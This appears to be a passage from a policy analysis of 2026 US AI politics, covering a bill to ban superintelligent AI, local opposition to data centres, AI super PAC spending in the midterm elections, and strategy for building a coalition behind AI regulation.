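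Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 to turn the prohibition into law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for it. Both sponsors come from the left, and Sanders presents AI as a fight between workers and billionaires as well as a danger to humanity. That gives progressives a reason to support the bill and free-market conservatives a reason to distrust it. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

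Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban may win support more easily. In FLI's poll, 76% agreed that developers should not design AI to improve itself autonomously, copy itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. But the question combined four dangers, so it doesn't measure support for a ban on self-improvement alone, which is probably the least familiar of the four.

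### Data centres

Opposition to data centres has produced the most votes. On midterm election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Politicians from opposite ends of American politics have taken up the cause. In December 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed giving communities more power to refuse them.

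Data centres make AI salient to voters because a local one can raise a family's electricity bill or drain its water supply. They also unite voters who disagree about AI. In Gallup's March poll, 63% of Republicans opposed a local data centre, more than twice the share who later told YouGov that AI's risks were very serious. Democrats are more likely to object on environmental grounds, and AI's effect on the environment was one of the sharpest divisions between the parties in the AP-NORC poll.

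Neighbours who object to data centres are unreliable allies for people who fear advanced AI. A company could meet many of their objections by building its own power station, recycling its water and choosing an empty site. Navigator Research's *AI and Data Centers* found that the most appealing way to build more data centres was one that protects consumers from high costs and environmental damage. That deal could satisfy the neighbours while the company trained the same model. Local refusals could also push construction to other states or abroad. If enough places refused at once, they might still slow AI, since developers need enormous amounts of computing power, but most of the neighbours are not trying to do that.

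### The November midterms

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about data centres helped them. In South Carolina's Senate race, Democrat Annie Andrews called Republican Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her, although two funds linked to Leading the Future, the Tech Right's main fund, had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. That was the most the industry spent on any competitive race in the general election.

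Public First, the rival of Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards and receives much of its money from Anthropic. Like Leading the Future, it has one arm for each party. Both are super PACs, political funds that may spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Their biggest fight was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on the safety of advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on the issue, so voters did not have to choose between a supporter and an opponent of AI safety.

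Results elsewhere were poor for the industry. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by 4 November. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These totals are weak evidence about AI, however, because about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million came from cryptocurrency, including $64 million in Ohio's Senate race (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

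The midterms are also weak evidence that voters punished candidates for supporting the AI industry. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Trump was unpopular. Stan reports that most of the Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost, so siding with Public First did not save them. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI, Republicans who favoured safeguards should have done better than those who opposed them.

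Politicians may still conclude that data centres cost Graham her race, and those who do will act on that belief. Even before the election, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described AI super PACs changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### A broad alliance or a party base?

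The first reason to build a broad alliance is the number of votes a law needs in Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who opposes slowing AI, can veto any of them until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. A party with 51 senators would need 9 from the other side to pass most laws and 16 to override a veto. Whatever Democratic voters come to think about AI, their party can't regulate it nationally before 2029 without Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override him.

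Members of a coalition can accept a rule while disagreeing about the principle behind it, an arrangement that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has called an "incompletely theorised agreement". Safety testing suits this kind of agreement because a Republican can support it to keep weapons from terrorists and a Democrat can support it to restrain AI companies. Keeping both parties in the coalition also makes it harder for voters to identify concern about AI with one party, the process that hardened opinion on climate change.

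Broad alliances have weaknesses that were not apparent in the 2025 Senate vote. They are better at blocking policies than at passing them, and opponents can draw members away one at a time with concessions such as a children's exemption or a cheaper electricity contract. They can also end up with a rule so general that it changes nothing. And because no single organisation or party is responsible for the issue, dropping it may have no consequences for anyone.

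A party base solves that last problem. Parties decide which bills reach a vote, and they raise money and can punish inaction in primaries. By YouGov's measure, 53% of Democrats are already alarmed. Democrats also govern large states, and New York and California have shown that a state can regulate advanced AI without Republican votes, as long as Congress and the courts leave its law in place. But laws that depend on one party can be repealed when it loses its majority, as when Republicans repealed much of the Democrats' 2022 climate law three years after it passed.

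Neither party has such a base yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on the issue. When Fox News (2026) made voters choose between the parties in April, 51% picked the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Among Republicans, 13% picked the Democrats. Democrats would also have to unite behind a cause that divides their donors, since the industry's funds support Democrats too.

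Whether campaigners should seek support from both parties or make AI a Democratic cause depends on the policy. Testing, whistleblower protection and human control already have the votes in both parties, so making them a Democratic cause would give up Republican support for little in return. Campaigners might most want an intense party base for a ban on more powerful AI, but Democrats prefer guardrails to a ban by more than two to one. A campaign for a ban would therefore have to persuade Democrats first, and then overcome opposition from Republicans and the president. Data centres are the exception, because opponents can win locally without either party's leaders. Voters in both parties are already doing so, although mostly for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone can control the AI.
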